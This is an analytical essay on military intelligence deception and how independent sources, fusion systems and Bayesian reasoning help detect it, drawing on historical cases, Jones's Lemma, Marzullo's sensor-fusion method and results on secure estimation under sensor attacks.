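# Separate Intelligence Sources as a Defense Against Deception of a Single Fusion System

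## Intelligence channels, fusion and deception

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what forces an opponent has, where they are and how the opponent intends to use them. An intelligence service gets information through many channels, such as a network of agents, a radio interception station, an aircraft with a camera or a foreign newspaper. An opponent who knows of a channel can try to feed it false information. One common defence is to collect through different kinds of channels, keep them separate and compare the results.

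*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA by Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), divided the receiving side into channel monitors, who collect signals; analysts, who evaluate and combine them; and gatekeepers, who decide which results reach the people who act. A signal can fail anywhere between the channel and the commander. It may never arrive, or arrive garbled, or arrive intact only for an analyst to misread or dismiss it. A deceiver faces these hazards as much as an honest informant does, since a planted clue has no effect until somebody picks it up and draws the intended conclusion.

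### Human and technical streams

Intelligence channels fall into two broad streams: human reporting, from people such as agents, defectors and prisoners, and technical reporting, from sensors and intercepts, which includes photographs, radar tracks and recorded radio traffic.

An agent in a headquarters can report what a general plans to do next month, before there is any physical sign of the plan. A satellite image can show how many vehicles are in a depot, but not why they are there. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, judged that advances in technical collection had helped the United States answer specific questions of limited scope but had done little to improve its estimates of intentions, strategy or political dynamics. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but a sharper image of a depot still doesn't show why the vehicles are there. Intercepts blur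 the line between human and technical sources. A machine records them, but they contain people's words, so an intercepted order can reveal an intention as well as any agent can.

The streams also fail in different ways. A human report may be false because the agent lies, because somebody lied to the agent, or because the opponent has caught the agent and now dictates the messages. Daniel and colleagues recount that for several years German military intelligence ran all the Allied agents in Holland by radio, while the British were doing much the same to German agents in England. Handlers may not look hard for signs that an opponent controls their agents. German spymasters were paid according to how well their agents performed, which gave them a reason to keep believing in those agents.

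Heuer treats photographs and documents as generally more reliable than human sources, but even an accurate photograph can mislead if it shows a dummy tank. A deceiver fools a technical source by altering the scene in front of the sensor or by shaping the habits of the people who read its output. In February 1942 the German warships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* dashed through the English Channel undetected. The Germans had increased their jamming of British coastal radar so gradually that the operators had grown used to it.

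Fooling both streams at once takes more effort than fooling one. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-13.4* (2019), a field manual for deception planners, lists physical means, such as decoys and troop movements; technical means, such as radio networks that imitate a unit, or artificial odours; and administrative means, such as requests for port calls or overflights. Planners normally combine them because different sensors pick up different traces of the same activity. A dummy tank, for example, may look real on camera but give off no heat or radio traffic.

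Fusion combines reports from several channels into one estimate or picture. An officer with a map and messages can do it, and so can software. A photograph may give the position of a column, an intercept the name of the unit and an agent the date it will move, and a commander can do more with the combination than with any one of the three. Fusion also lets analysts check one channel against another, but the commander sees the combined picture and may never see the reports behind it. In U.S. Army terms, a fusion centre is a "filter", a point on the route to the decision maker that aggregates information or adds bias to it. Deception planners study the filters on each route before they choose what to send through it.

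### Hiding the real and showing the false

Daniel and colleagues define deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) calls its two sides dissimulation (hiding what is real) and simulation (showing what is false). A commander who secretly moves an army south has to hide it there, and will usually want to show the opponent an army somewhere else. Deceptions usually mix the false with a good deal that is true. One specialist Daniel and colleagues cite thought that a deception scenario should be 80 to 90 percent true, so most of what a suspicious analyst checks will be correct.

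A deception succeeds only when the target believes the story and then acts on it in a way that benefits the deceiver.

Deception can affect its target in two ways. Ambiguity-increasing deception creates doubt. Suppose a defender holds a river with three crossings and has one armoured reserve. The attacker assembles boats opposite all three and leaks several contradictory attack dates. The defender cannot rule out any crossing or date, and so divides the reserve or waits for better information until it is too late.

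Misleading deception, which the U.S. Army calls ambiguity-decreasing, is meant to make the victim "especially certain and very wrong". Here the attacker assembles boats only in the north, generates heavy radio traffic there, and lets the defender capture a courier carrying a map of the northern bank. The defender sends the whole reserve north, and the attack comes in the south.

Deception rarely produces complete false certainty, because prudent commanders keep some resources in reserve for other possibilities, and attempts to mislead often only confuse. Daniel and colleagues therefore place outcomes on a continuum from confusion to complete misdirection. They put Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme to draw German attention to Calais in 1944, about three quarters of the way towards complete misdirection on the eve of the Normandy landings.

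A defender who compares channels to detect deception learns little from one more contradiction when the deceiver wants to create doubt, because the channels already contradict one another. Creating false certainty requires the channels to agree, so a single report that does not fit may stand out if someone is willing to take it seriously.

### Controlled and uncontrolled channels

Whether such a report arrives depends on how much of the defender's collection the deceiver controls. In a controlled channel, such as a network of double agents, the deceiver decides the content. An uncontrolled channel is one the deceiver can neither feed nor block. Many channels are only partly controlled. For example, a deceiver can put dummies in a field but not decide where the reconnaissance aircraft will fly.

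The British faced both situations in the Second World War. In England, according to Daniel and colleagues, they had almost complete control of the information that reached Germany because the country was an island, they had turned the whole German spy network, and German air reconnaissance had declined. In the Mediterranean and northern Africa, independent German agents kept sending back observations and hearsay whatever the British planners did. Deception there was harder, less precise and less predictable.

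Deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels for confirming the real situation, but the target is more likely to believe the deceiver's story when the deceiver manipulates more of those channels. The U.S. Army names this problem after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime technical intelligence. Its manual calls evidence that contradicts the story a "competing observable." Planners can keep such evidence secret, disable the channel that would carry it, or accept the risk that the enemy will notice it.

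Researchers disagree about how much danger uncontrolled channels pose to a deceiver. Daniel and colleagues expect the target to question even a well-orchestrated story if a few contrary reports are prominent enough. Heuer, who also wrote a chapter of their volume, argues that people fit contrary evidence into what they already believe, and that this generally cancels the danger. His evidence comes largely from laboratory psychology, and he admits that it is hard to show that such a bias was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgment.

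These views concern different steps. A channel that the deceiver does not control can supply a contrary report, but analysts may still give that report too little weight. An analyst who already knows what the other channels have shown can easily explain it away. This is the main reason for separate processing, in which analysts interpret each stream without seeing the conclusions drawn from the others and compare the results only afterwards.

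### Four meanings of "independent sources"

Reid and Black (2020), in *Toward a holistic model of deception*, review defences that include a "law of multiple sensors", the examination of several channels for deceit, and they favour checking different sources for consistency. But deceivers know that their targets do this. In a September 1944 report that Daniel and colleagues discuss, an Allied deception planner wrote that an enemy will react to information from one source only if at least one other source confirms it. A competent deceiver therefore provides the second source, so a defender cannot tell from consistency alone whether two matching reports are true or part of a well-made deception.

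The usual answer is that the sources must be independent. That word can mean at least four things, which it is worth keeping apart:

- Separate collection: the reports come in by different channels, for instance an agent and a camera.
- Separate processing: different analysts interpret each stream, and none of them sees the others' conclusions before the comparison.
- Separate reporting: each result reaches the decision maker on its own, without first passing into a single merged estimate.
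- Freedom from a common cause: nothing exists that could make the reports wrong together.

A service can arrange separate collection, processing and reporting by choosing who does each, but it cannot ensure in the same way that the reports have no common cause. That cause may be one deceiver, one original source or one model that every analyst uses, and an organisation chart will not show it. Independence is also a matter of degree, since any two reports about the same army have something in common.

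The most familiar example is circular reporting, in which a service receives one claim by several routes and counts it as several sources. An agent might report a rumour that a newspaper also prints, and an allied service might then pass on the newspaper's story as its own information. According to the encyclopedia article *Circular reporting*, this often results from careless work, but a source can also do it deliberately to make a claim look better supported than it is.

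The defender on the river could have the other three kinds of independence and still lack this one. One agency runs an agent in a town opposite the northern crossing, another intercepts radio traffic, and the air force takes photographs. Each has its own analysts, who do not see the others' work, and each reports separately to the commander. All three report an armoured division in the north.

The reported division does not exist. The attacker's police arrested the agent in the spring and have written his messages since. A few signallers in lorries produce the radio traffic, and a company of engineers puts up the dummy tanks that appear in the photographs. Although the commander keeps collection, processing and reporting separate, all three sources carry a story written by one deception staff. Their agreement is some evidence that the division exists, because the attacker had to do three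 jobs well to produce it, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected reports.

Now suppose that a railway clerk far behind the front, whom the attacker does not know about, reports that no armour has gone north. The clerk is an uncontrolled channel, and the report gives the commander a reason to doubt the other three channels.

In a variation of the story, the attacker attempts no deception, but every report, including the clerk's, now goes through the same software, which identifies units and combines the evidence. A fault makes the software mistake a certain kind of supply column for an armoured division. It misreads both the photographs and the intercepts, and it gives less weight to the clerk's report because that report conflicts with the rest. The error survives even though the service has added an honest channel that no enemy controls, because the common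 cause is now inside the service.

The question is therefore which of the four kinds of independence makes deception detectable, and whether the answer is the same when the error lies in the fusion system. Comparing channels may show that something is wrong without showing what is true, so a target who suspects deception still has to choose between the rival accounts. Channels also often disagree when there is no deception, so a service that treats every mismatch as deception will reject good information.

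The US military is moving much of its analysis onto one platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which fuses separate systems, data streams and intelligence for commanders. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

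## How much agreement between sources proves

Agreement between reports is evidence that they are true only to the extent that they would have been unlikely to agree if false. An analyst therefore has to judge how hard it is to fake several kinds of evidence at once and how likely the opponent is to have done so.

### Practical jokes and counterfeits

R. V. Jones, Churchill's wartime chief of scientific intelligence, concluded that counterfeits are much easier to detect when the examiner uses different physical methods together. He developed much of his thinking about deception from practical jokes, and in 1957 he published an article on their theory and relevance to physics, which *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) cites as a link between physics and humour. His early experiments were telephone hoaxes. A hoaxer on the telephone only has to counterfeit a voice,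 whereas one who turns up at the door also needs a face, suitable clothes and perhaps a bag of tools.

A real tank is heavy, has a warm engine, reflects radar, leaves tracks and needs fuel lorries, all without anyone having to fake it. The builder of a dummy must supply each of these properties separately, and will usually supply only the ones the enemy is likely to check. A second camera repeats the test the dummy was built to pass, but a heat sensor checks a property the builder may have left out. Similarly, radar chaff, strips of foil that return false echoes, does not look like an aircraft to an observer with binoculars. Using different kinds of sources at the same time also helps, because the dummy's heat, position and movements then have to match one another.

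*FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, from an older US Army manual on battlefield deception, describes how the Germans pretended in 1941 to prepare an invasion of south-east England to cover the movement of their forces towards Russia. The imaginary force included eight infantry divisions, and real soldiers took swimming lessons and practised beach assaults. But the planners had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry the invaders, so anyone who counted boats as well as soldiers had reason to doubt the story.

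Jones gradually developed his observation about counterfeits into the "Law of Multiple Sensors", the principle that the more kinds of sensor an investigator uses to examine a deception, the more likely one of them is to detect a flaw. Barton Whaley, an American scholar who also compiled counts of past military deceptions, studied methods of detection well beyond the military. He compared forty-six kinds of detective and found that all but one used the same general procedures. He held that deception can always be detected in theory, and often in practice.

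*Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) connects this confidence with a rule, credited to both Whaley and Jones, that creating a deception also creates the clues needed to detect it. Whaley added that there must be at least two such clues, one in what the deceiver hides and one in what the deceiver shows instead. If a commander secretly moves armour south and sets up dummies in the north, the southern roads carry unexplained traffic and the northern camp lacks something a real camp would have.

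Even if Whaley is right that the clues always exist, the defender still needs a source that can detect them. A defender with only visible-light cameras, for example, cannot tell that a dummy tank gives off no heat.

Porter doubts that the rule holds at all for computer networks. A digital decoy takes only a few keystrokes to make, far less money and labour than an inflatable aircraft. Intruders can alter the logs that record their actions, launch an attack from a previous victim's machine, or plant traces that point to somebody else. If an investigator compares three logs, the same intruder may have written all of them. Porter puts more hope in what remains hard to fake, above all the size of the organisation behind an attack. The Russian-backed group APT29 mostly used techniques that a lone hacker could have used, but its pace, its quick recovery after defenders removed it and its careful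 choice of targets pointed to a large and well-run organisation. Porter's argument is much like Jones's, but it relies on staffing rather than heat or weight.

Physical sensors can also be fooled by inexpensive fakes. *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Posey and Zesinger, 2025) describes emitters that mask a platform's identity across several parts of the spectrum, so that an adversary with an array of sensors might believe it had detected an unarmed cargo plane. Sensors that work on different physical principles give less protection if one device can deceive them all.

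### Jones's Lemma

A CIA research paper from the early 1980s, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, gave the name "Jones's Lemma" to a rule with two parts. Deception becomes harder as the target has more channels of information, but, within limits, it becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of them. The US Army manual adopted both parts as doctrine. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* gives only the first part, calls it the "Jones Dilemma", and applies it to defenders who cross-check different records of network traffic.

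The two halves are consistent because one concerns all the target's channels and the other only those the deceiver controls. A new channel helps a service detect deception if the opponent can't manipulate it, but otherwise gives the opponent another way to deceive the service.

Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, expected the growth of travel, trade, television and the internet to bring in more information but also to give foreign governments more ways to plant it. Godson and Wirtz thought diplomats, academics and business travellers make convincing carriers because they seem to have come across their information by accident.

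A larger collection budget also doesn't necessarily buy more kinds of channel. Around 1970, an adviser to the NRO (the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites) warned of a growing dependence on a single type of source. Satellites had done so well that interest and money were moving away from other systems. The adviser compared this to a fish trap, which is easy to swim further into. In the same memorandum, the adviser asked for better spies and defectors and recommended eleven of Jones's papers.

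### Three reports and no deceiver

The lemma gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can give the size, at least for an invented case.

Suppose that before any reports arrive, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an enemy army is in the north. Three channels cover the area. Each has an 80% chance of reporting an army if there is one, and a 20% chance of reporting one if there isn't. All three report an army.

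The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Bayes's rule is then:

odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting these reports if the army exists, divided by the chance of getting them if it doesn't. For one report it is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises the probability from 30% to about 63%. If the channels are independent, the ratios multiply, so two reports give a ratio of 16 and a probability of about 87%, and three give a ratio of 64 and a probability of about 96%.

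The multiplication requires the channels to be independent, meaning that once we fix whether the army is there, an error in one channel does not make an error in another more likely. Their reports should still tend to agree, since the same army causes them. If there is no army in the north, independence makes the chance that all three channels raise a false alarm 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The 96% is high mainly because this chance is so low.

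### One deceiver behind every report

Now allow for deception. Let *d* be the chance that, if there is no army, one deceiver is running all three channels and making each of them report one. The false agreement can then come about in two ways:

chance of three reports if there is no army = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.008

If *d* is 10%, the chance of three reports when there is no army is about 10.7%, more than thirteen times the chance that three honest sources would all be wrong by coincidence. The chance of three reports if the army exists is still 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 64 to about 4.8, only a little more than that of one honest report, and the probability of an army falls from 96% to about 67%.

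With *d* at 50%, the three reports provide almost no evidence. They had a 51.2% chance of arriving if the army exists and a 50.4% chance if it doesn't, so the probability that the army exists stays at about 30%.

Collecting more reports of the same kind cannot fix this. However many channels there are, the chance that they all agree when there is no army is at least *d*, because the deceiver alone makes them agree that often. The chance that they agree when the army exists is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/*d*. If *d* is 10%, the ratio is at most 10, which would raise the analyst's estimate that the army exists from 30% to about 81%.

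Better sensors don't raise the ceiling. Three channels that never miss a real army and never make an honest mistake would bring the analyst exactly to 81%, because dummies could still fool them. Ordinary channels can't reach the ceiling, and extra agreement between them eventually makes a real army less likely. If each channel misses a real army one time in five, ten honest channels would all report it only about 11% of the time, while a deceiver who controls all ten can always produce ten reports. With *d* fixed at 10%, the probability of a real army is about 63% after four agreeing reports, 58% after five and 32% after ten.

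This also explains why controlled channels make a story more believable. If an analyst never considers *d*, their confidence rises from 63% to 87% to 96% as the deceiver adds planted reports one at a time. This analyst treats dependent reports as independent, a mistake people readily make.

The ceiling is the same when the common cause is an error rather than an enemy. For example, *d* could be the chance that all three reports come from one mistaken newspaper story, or that one faulty program misread three sets of raw data.

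### When a channel reports nothing

Suppose there is also a fourth, uncontrolled channel, such as the railway clerk in the earlier river example, who is as reliable as the other channels but doesn't report an army. The chance of no report is 20% if the army exists and 80% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of one quarter. This lowers the probability that the army exists from 67% to about 34%.

After the three agreeing reports, with *d* at 10%, the analyst should assign probabilities of about 67% to a real army, 31% to a deception and 2% to honest coincidence. The clerk's silence changes these to about 34%, 62% and 4%. One uncontrolled channel makes deception the most likely explanation, even though it carries no information about who might be deceiving whom.

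If the clerk had reported an army instead, the probability would have risen from 67% to about 89%. This exceeds the 81% ceiling because the ceiling applies only to channels that the deceiver would control. An analyst who allows for *d* should therefore prefer one report from outside the deceiver's reach to any number from inside it. If *d* were zero, the clerk's silence would matter much less, lowering the probability only from 96% to about 87%, because the clerk would be one dissenter against three witnesses whom nobody had reason to suspect.

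Silence is useful evidence only if the channel would have seen the army. Suppose the clerk works on a branch line that an army would seldom use, so he has a 25% chance of reporting a real army and, as before, a 20% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94, which lowers the probability of an army from 67% to 66%. If the two chances were equal, the analyst would learn nothing from the silence.

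Allied planners made this mistake in 1944, when part of their deception suggested an attack on Norway. Ultra, their source of decrypted German messages, showed no major movement of troops out of Norway, and they took this as proof that the Germans believed in the threat. According to the US Army manual, Hitler kept the troops there because he considered Norway his "zone of destiny", and would have done so whether or not the deception worked. The absence of movement was about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

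The planners of the invasion of Sicily considered staging false threats against many places around the Mediterranean and beyond. They dropped several, partly because Sicily would have been almost the only objective without a threat, and the Germans might have noticed. The absence of rumours about Sicily would have been evidence that it was the real target, because such an obvious objective should have attracted at least some.

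Porter applies the same test to hackers who claim to be independent activists. A real group should have left traces of earlier activity on forums, so an investigator who searches the right forums and finds none has some evidence that the group is a front. An investigator who searches the wrong ones would find nothing whether or not the group was real.

A channel that reports "no army here" is also different from one that has sent nothing. The clerk may be ill, the line may be down, or the police may have visited the clerk. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* raises this problem with the question of whether network defenders assume a malfunction or a deception when their sensors disagree. In the calculation, the clerk's 20% chance of missing a real army has to include every ordinary reason for silence. If the enemy can silence the clerk, the channel no longer counts as uncontrolled, and its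 silence should be given much less weight.

### Where the chance of deception comes from

The calculation's weak point is that someone has to guess *d*. The table varies that guess and keeps the rest of the example fixed. The columns after the first show the probability that the army exists, and the ceiling is the highest probability that any number of controllable channels could give.

| *d* | Three channels agree | Ceiling | Uncontrolled channel silent | Uncontrolled channel confirms |
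|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | none | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| 5% | 79% | 90% | 49% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% | 81% | 34% | 89% |
| 20% | 52% | 68% | 21% | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% | 10% | 64% |

Two sensible analysts could easily disagree about whether *d* is 1% or 20%. The probability that three agreeing reports are correct is 92% if *d* is 1%, but little better than 50% if *d* is 20%. Bayes's rule cannot determine which value is right, but it does show that even a small *d* matters. At 1%, false agreement is already more likely to come from a deceiver than from honest errors that happen to coincide.

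Godson and Wirtz argue that a successful deception campaign needs an overall plan, coordinated action by many departments, a way to keep accurate information from the target, and feedback on what the target believes. An opponent who can't manage all that is unlikely to deceive through three different kinds of channel at once, which is a reason to set *d* low. That reason is weaker where Porter's keystrokes or a multi-spectral emitter would be enough to do so. The opponent's habits also matter, since Godson and Wirtz thought that democracies deceive mostly in wartime and that authoritarian governments do so as a regular way of ruling.

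Past experience is a less reliable guide than it seems, because a service knows only about the deceptions it discovered and may still have the successful ones on file as good intelligence. The adviser to the NRO attributed much of the American success against the Soviet Union to "a peculiar form of Soviet cooperation", and thought that failure to recognise this had made the intelligence community smug. If the Soviets had not tried very hard to hide things, that success is weak evidence of how the community would perform against an adversary who did.

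A deceiver may also save a channel for the occasion that matters most. The US Army manual advises planners to consider holding deception assets in reserve until the stakes are high, and cautions that an enemy's conduct on lesser occasions may then be no guide. An agent who has reported accurately for five years may be honest, or may be building trust for a later deception. The agent's record is therefore least informative when the stakes are high, which is when the analyst most wants to rely on it.

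People can set *d* too high or too low. Early in the war, a German aircraft came down by mistake near Malines in Belgium, and the officers aboard failed to burn their plans for an attack on Holland and Belgium. The Belgian authorities set *d* too high, deciding that nobody could be so careless and dismissing the plans as a plant. In North Africa, the British printed a map that misrepresented the ground around the Alam el Halfa ridge and left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. The Germans set *d* too low and believed the map. Neither the Belgians nor the Germans had an obvious way to tell from the document alone whether it was genuine.

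A service may also accept a false account because it is convenient, and an estimate of *d* won't help if the service would rather not act on it. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany discovered breaches of the Treaty of Versailles but accepted harmless explanations for them. Godson and Wirtz quote a British naval inspector who told his German counterpart that not a word had been true, and thanked him for putting it so cleverly that the inspectors had been in a position to believe it.

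A channel the opponent doesn't control makes the answer less sensitive to the guess at *d* only when it confirms the story. Moving *d* from 1% to 20% then lowers the answer from 98% to 81%, a much smaller fall than without the channel. If the channel is silent, the same change lowers the answer from 75% to 21%, a larger fall than without the channel. The analyst can at least see that *d* is now worth debating, and can look for another channel the opponent doesn't control.

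Calling a channel "uncontrolled" is partly a guess. According to the US Army manual, people have kept insisting that a double agent was genuine despite strong evidence of enemy control. Suppose that the fourth channel confirms the army, with *d* at 10%, but that a deceiver who controls the other three might also control this one. If the chance of that is zero, the army's probability is 89%, as in the table. The probability falls to 82% if the chance is one in five, and to 74% if it is one in two. If the deceiver would certainly control the fourth channel too, the probability is 63%, which is lower than it was after the first three reports.

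## Separate and pooled processing compared in theory

An intelligence service that collects through separate channels can process each stream separately or give all the raw data to one analyst or program. There are exact results about both arrangements in statistics and control engineering, though mostly for sensors with numerical output.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose two sensors estimate how far an enemy column has travelled along a road. One puts it at kilometre 40 and the other at kilometre 46, each with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 kilometre. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is the average, kilometre 43. Its standard error is 1/√2, or about 0.71 kilometres, so it looks more precise than either reading.

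That standard error depends only on the errors of the two sensors, so it is 0.71 whether their readings differ by 6 kilometres, by 60 or not at all. A fusion system that adds the usual 95% margin will place the column between about 41.6 and 44.4, a range that contains neither reading. If the reading of 46 came from a column of dummies, the commander will search the wrong stretch of road.

A large residual, the gap between one source's report and the value the others imply, warns that something is wrong. The difference between two independent readings has a standard error of √2, or about 1.41 kilometres, so a gap of 6 kilometres is 4.2 standard errors. If neither sensor were deceived, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 45,000 comparisons. A commander who receives both readings can see the discrepancy. One who receives only the average can't recover it, because readings just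 2 kilometres apart, 42 and 44, would give the same average.

This is a reason to keep the residual, but a pooled system could also do that by reporting the disagreement along with the average. Separate processing matters earlier, when an analyst interprets raw material such as a blurred photograph. Suppose the analyst who would have reported 46 sees the other result first, decides that 46 must be too high and reports 43. This halves the residual to 3 kilometres, or 2.1 standard errors, before anyone can measure it. Without deception, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 30 comparisons.

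### Weak anomalies in two streams

Pooling has the advantage when a deception leaves faint traces in several streams. Suppose a camp's radio traffic and its count of supply lorries are each 1.5 standard errors below what a real division would produce. If a separate team watches each stream and raises an alarm only at 2 standard errors, both teams will report nothing unusual.

An analyst with both sets of figures can add the anomalies to get 3. The standard error of the sum rises only to √2, because independent errors partly cancel. The combined anomaly is therefore 3/√2, or about 2.1 standard errors, which is enough for an alarm. Four such streams would give 3.0 standard errors.

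The gain depends on the errors being independent. Bad weather, for example, might hamper both the interception and the counting of lorries. If the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.125, the combined anomaly falls below 2. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it stays at 1.5 and the extra stream adds nothing.

In general, an analyst who has all the raw data and a correct model of the sources can do at least as well as one who receives separate summaries, because the pooled analyst could always write the same summaries and ignore everything else. The extra data usually helps, since a summary of "nothing unusual" can cover an anomaly of 1.5 as well as one of zero. *Decentralized Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Asynchronous Communication* (2009) adds that summaries lose detail about when things happened. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) proves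 that, for the class of networks it studies, no decentralised strategy can close the gap with the best centralised system. This gap also means that the separate decision makers take longer to become equally reliable.

The model has to be correct about how large each source's errors are, how those errors depend on one another and what kinds of deception are possible. Kilometre 43 is the right answer under a model which assumes that both sensors are detecting the real column. A model that allows for dummies would put the column near 40 or near 46, and probably not in between. A pooled system whose model leaves out deception can calculate the wrong answer even with complete data.

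A pooled test can also be poorly suited to a particular deception. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2019) compares one central detector with a set of local ones and finds that either can do better. The comparison holds the overall false-alarm rate equal, which matters because two teams with separate alarms have two chances to raise a false one. For the camp, the table shows the chance of detecting the deception when the overall chance of a false alarm is likewise held equal, at 5%, and alarms respond only to shortfalls.

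| Anomaly, in standard errors | One alarm on the sum | One alarm on each stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in both streams | 68% | 54% |
| 3 in one stream, none in the other | 68% | 86% |

Adding the streams together dilutes a mistake that the deceiver makes in only one of them. An analyst with all the raw data could test both the sum and the individual streams, with a slightly higher threshold for each test, but would have to think of doing so.

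When the streams are collected separately, processing them separately adds no information and can lose some. The value of separate processing is that it limits errors in analysis. It stops one analyst's conclusion from influencing another's reading, and it confines a mistaken model to one of the results being compared, provided the teams don't all use the same model.

### Marzullo's interval method

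The calculations so far require an analyst to know how large each source's errors usually are. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method that needs only a limit on how many sources are wrong. Marzullo designed it for programs that control physical processes, such as chemical reactions. Each sensor reports a range, and the sensor is correct if its range contains the true value. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges. The method returns the range from the lowest to the highest value that meets this condition.

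Suppose a camera, a radar and an agent each report how many kilometres a column is from a town, and at most one report is false. The camera gives 8–12, the radar 11–13 and the agent 14–15. The true distance must lie in at least two of these ranges, and only the values from 11 to 12 do. The agent's range includes none of these values, so the agent's report must be false.

Now suppose that the enemy, who controls the agent, has it report 12–14 instead. The camera and radar still overlap at 11–12, but the radar and agent now overlap at 12–13, so the answer widens to 11–13. All three ranges overlap this answer, so the method identifies none of the channels as faulty. All three could even be correct, if the distance were exactly 12.

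In a middle case, the agent reports 12.5–14, which no longer overlaps the camera's range, so either the camera or the agent must be false. The method again returns 11–13, but it gives no way to tell which of the two to reject. Marzullo acknowledged that the test would probably miss some incorrect sensors.

A small lie therefore serves the deceiver better than a large one, which loses the deceiver the agent and leaves the defender with a precise answer. The small lie doubles the width of the answer and keeps the agent in use. But it also achieves less, since the agent can't push either end of the answer outside 8–13. Any value in two of the three ranges must be in at least one honest range.

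The more precise the honest channels are, the smaller a lie must be to go undetected. If the radar had reported 11–12.2, the agent's 12–14 would have extended the answer only to 12.2. A deceiver who wants an army to appear 200 kilometres from its true position will usually need to control more channels, because a lie that large would fall outside the honest channels' ranges.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a theorem-proving program to check that the answer always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are false. Rushby also showed that the answer can jump as a false reading moves towards the correct ones. In the example, the upper end jumps from 12 to 13 as soon as the agent's range reaches down to 13. In an automatic control system, this jump could jolt the machinery.

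Rushby generally prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier. When one sensor may be false, their rule takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit. It gives 11–13 for all three versions of the agent's report, so it avoids the jump, but the range doesn't narrow when the lie is obvious.

Alarms based on residuals can also miss small deceptions. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the alarm's threshold and keeps every deviation within it. The threshold applies to each time step, so deviations can build up gradually, as German jamming of British radar did before the Channel dash of 1942.

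Tian and colleagues' remedy is to make the residual larger. The defender uses secure sensors to work out the range of readings a suspect sensor could give if it were not under attack, then adds small changes to the vehicle's steering. The attacker can predict the normal steering but not these changes, so the false readings drift out of that range. They tested the method in simulations of a drone with false satellite-navigation and laser-ranging data. The method works only if the defender already has some sensors that the attacker can't reach.

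### How many false channels are too many

Marzullo's method can give a badly wrong answer if the limit on false channels is too low. Suppose the camera correctly reports 11–13, but the deceiver controls both the radar and the agent, which report 14–15 and 14–16. If the defender allows for only one false channel, the method returns 14–15 and rejects the camera's report.

Even when the limit is correct, the answer may be too wide to use. If the camera reports 8–12, the radar 11–13 and a false agent 0–100, the method returns 8–13, which is wider than either honest range. Marzullo proved that the answer is never wider than the widest honest range if fewer than a third of the sensors are false, so this guarantee requires at least four sensors when one is false. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors with one to seven faulty and found that the method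 performed well when no more than a third were faulty.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, asked what any method could achieve. They consider a system whose state, for example a set of positions and speeds, changes by a known linear rule. An attacker controls up to *q* of the system's *p* sensors, the same ones throughout, and can make them report anything. The defender doesn't know which sensors are compromised.

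They prove that the defender can always recover the true state if and only if, for every pair of different states, more than 2*q* sensors would each show a difference at some point during the observation. Let *z* be the difference between two states, *C* the matrix that turns a state into sensor readings, and *A* the matrix that carries the state forward one step. For every nonzero *z*, more than 2*q* sensors must have a nonzero entry somewhere in *Cz*, *CAz*, *CA*²*z* and so on.

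A case with four channels shows why the number is 2*q*. Suppose up to two channels may be false. The camera and the radar report an army in the north, while the agent and the intercepts report none. Either there is an army and the agent and the intercepts are false, or there is no army and the camera and the radar are false. Both explanations need two false channels and produce the same reports, so analyzing the reports cannot show which is true. A fifth channel would resolve this, because the explanation it contradicted would then need three false channels.

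False sensors must therefore make up less than half of the total, which allows one in three, two in five or three in seven. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach this limit if the defender observes them for long enough. Checking whether a particular system reaches it is harder, because in the worst case the work doubles with every added sensor.

Only channels whose reports would differ depending on the answer count towards the limit on false channels. If only three of a service's ten channels would register an armoured division moving north, the service can tolerate one false channel on that question, not four. Longer observation can help, because a channel that can't detect the division today may detect its fuel convoys next week.

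Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, restate the condition as a requirement that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2*q* of them are removed. They also point out that, without some limit on the number of false sensors, neither more sensors nor longer observation solves the problem, because every new measurement can also be false. This is also why agreement can prove only so much in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

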